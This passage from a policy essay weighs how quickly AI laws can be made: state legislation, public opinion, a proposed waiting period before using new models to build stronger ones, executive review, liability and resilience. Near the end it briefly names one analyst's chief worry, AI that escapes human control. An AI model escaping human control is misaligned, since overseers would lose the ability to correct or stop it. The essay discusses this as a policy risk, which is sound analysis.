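Legislators sometimes correct such errors quickly, as with Colorado's AI act and New York's RAISE Act, but in both cases powerful companies wanted the change. An error that harms people with no lobbyists may last much longer, since Hare and Monogan found that states are slow to abandon existing policies.

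Supporters of delay also say legislators need time to learn. In an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a supporter of barring state AI laws suggests five years as the "sweet spot", long enough for Congress to study the technology. A five-year bar that began when ChatGPT came out would still be in force, and the length of task that leading models could complete grew 1,440-fold in the first 39 months after that release. A bar would also remove the state laws whose results Congress could study.

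A legislature that waits does not necessarily learn much about AI. *Regulating AI*, a study of state AI committees, found that 31 states had set one up and that 18 had published reports. The reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and covered the risks briefly and one at a time. Illinois copied California's frontier-model law without waiting to see how the law worked.

The value of waiting depends on the type of rule. When a harm is well understood and has a stable definition, lawmakers learn little by waiting. Broad rules on how companies use automated decisions are easier to get wrong and cover many more businesses. Frontier-model laws are the hardest case, because the harm could be very large and is poorly understood. Reporting and transparency duties are a reasonable start for these laws, since they are easy to correct and produce the information lawmakers need to write later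 rules.

### Whether opinion is a good guide

Americans clearly want rules on AI, but they are much less sure which ones. More than a third of CHIP50's respondents were unsure whether to worry more about too little regulation or too much. Support for SB 1047 varied by almost 50 points between polls, so a legislator trying to follow public opinion could have justified voting either way.

When surveyed, the public takes rare, large harms seriously. In Toscano and Stone's survey, almost as many people supported fines for an AI system that shut down a power plant as for a chatbot that persuaded a teenager to commit suicide. But states have passed many more laws on chatbots than on frontier models. Lobbying explains part of this difference. Public attention probably explains more, because grieving parents had testified about chatbots and no AI system had caused a catastrophe.

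Suppose one kind of AI harm injures 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of injuring 200,000 people at once. The second injures an average of 2,000 people a year, twice as many as the first, but the chance that it doesn't happen in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Over that decade, voters would probably hear about 10,000 injuries of the first kind and none of the second, and legislators who responded to public attention would focus on the smaller risk.

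Experts disagree about the size of the risk and about what to do, so replacing voters with experts wouldn't settle the matter. Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Both positions have substantial public support, judging by Quinnipiac's September poll.

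Public opinion is a better guide to the goals of AI law than to its technical details. People can judge how much risk they will accept, who should pay for precautions and whether a company should be accountable to anyone outside it. Few can judge whether 10²⁶ operations is the right threshold, so a poll on that would mostly record guesses. Legislators could follow the public on the goals and use the adaptive clauses to leave the details to people who can revise them.

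### Proposals that would act faster than statutes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei first argued that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier more generally.

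The speed limit is a waiting period. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build still more capable ones until perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. An agency could lengthen the period considerably. Congress would have to pass the rule only once, and it would then apply to every new model, however quickly they came. Anthropic says it will meanwhile try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

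Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland also calculates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the proposed wait would gain little time compared with how long states take to pass laws. Even Illinois, which was unusually quick, took about two months to enact its frontier-model law.

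The waiting period also depends on someone deciding when a model is "significantly" more capable. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the July models shows how hard that judgement can be, even for reviewers with access to internal data.

Presidents can act faster than Congress. CSIS traces a June 2026 White House order to the restricted release in April of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws on its own. The order invites developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It came about two months after the release, but participation is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but Congress had still not passed it four months later.

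Courts can apply old standards, such as reasonable care, to new products without waiting for a legislature to act. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI before any state had a companion chatbot law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants any federal law to leave liability under existing law intact and to let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, but warns that liability alone is not enough. A lawsuit usually follows the harm, and a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

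Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first test. TasteVal uses quick, checkable problems, the kind AI does best, so its three-month doubling may overstate progress in research as a whole.

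Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including models that anyone can download, so legislators don't have to predict what next year's models will do. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if governments restrict the release of a model, similar abilities will still become widely available within a few months.

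Resilience is practical for states because they and their local governments already run or fund many of the schools, hospitals and water systems that need protection, and legislators can pay for better defences in a regular budget. But better defences for hospitals might do little against Lifland's main worry, AI that escapes human control. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been slow to invest in resilience, which needs many agencies to cooperate. Mengesha adds that its benefits are spread thinly while its costs fall on particular organisations, so few groups lobby for it. Voters rarely notice attacks that good defences prevent, so resilience is unlikely to become a salient issue until defences fail.
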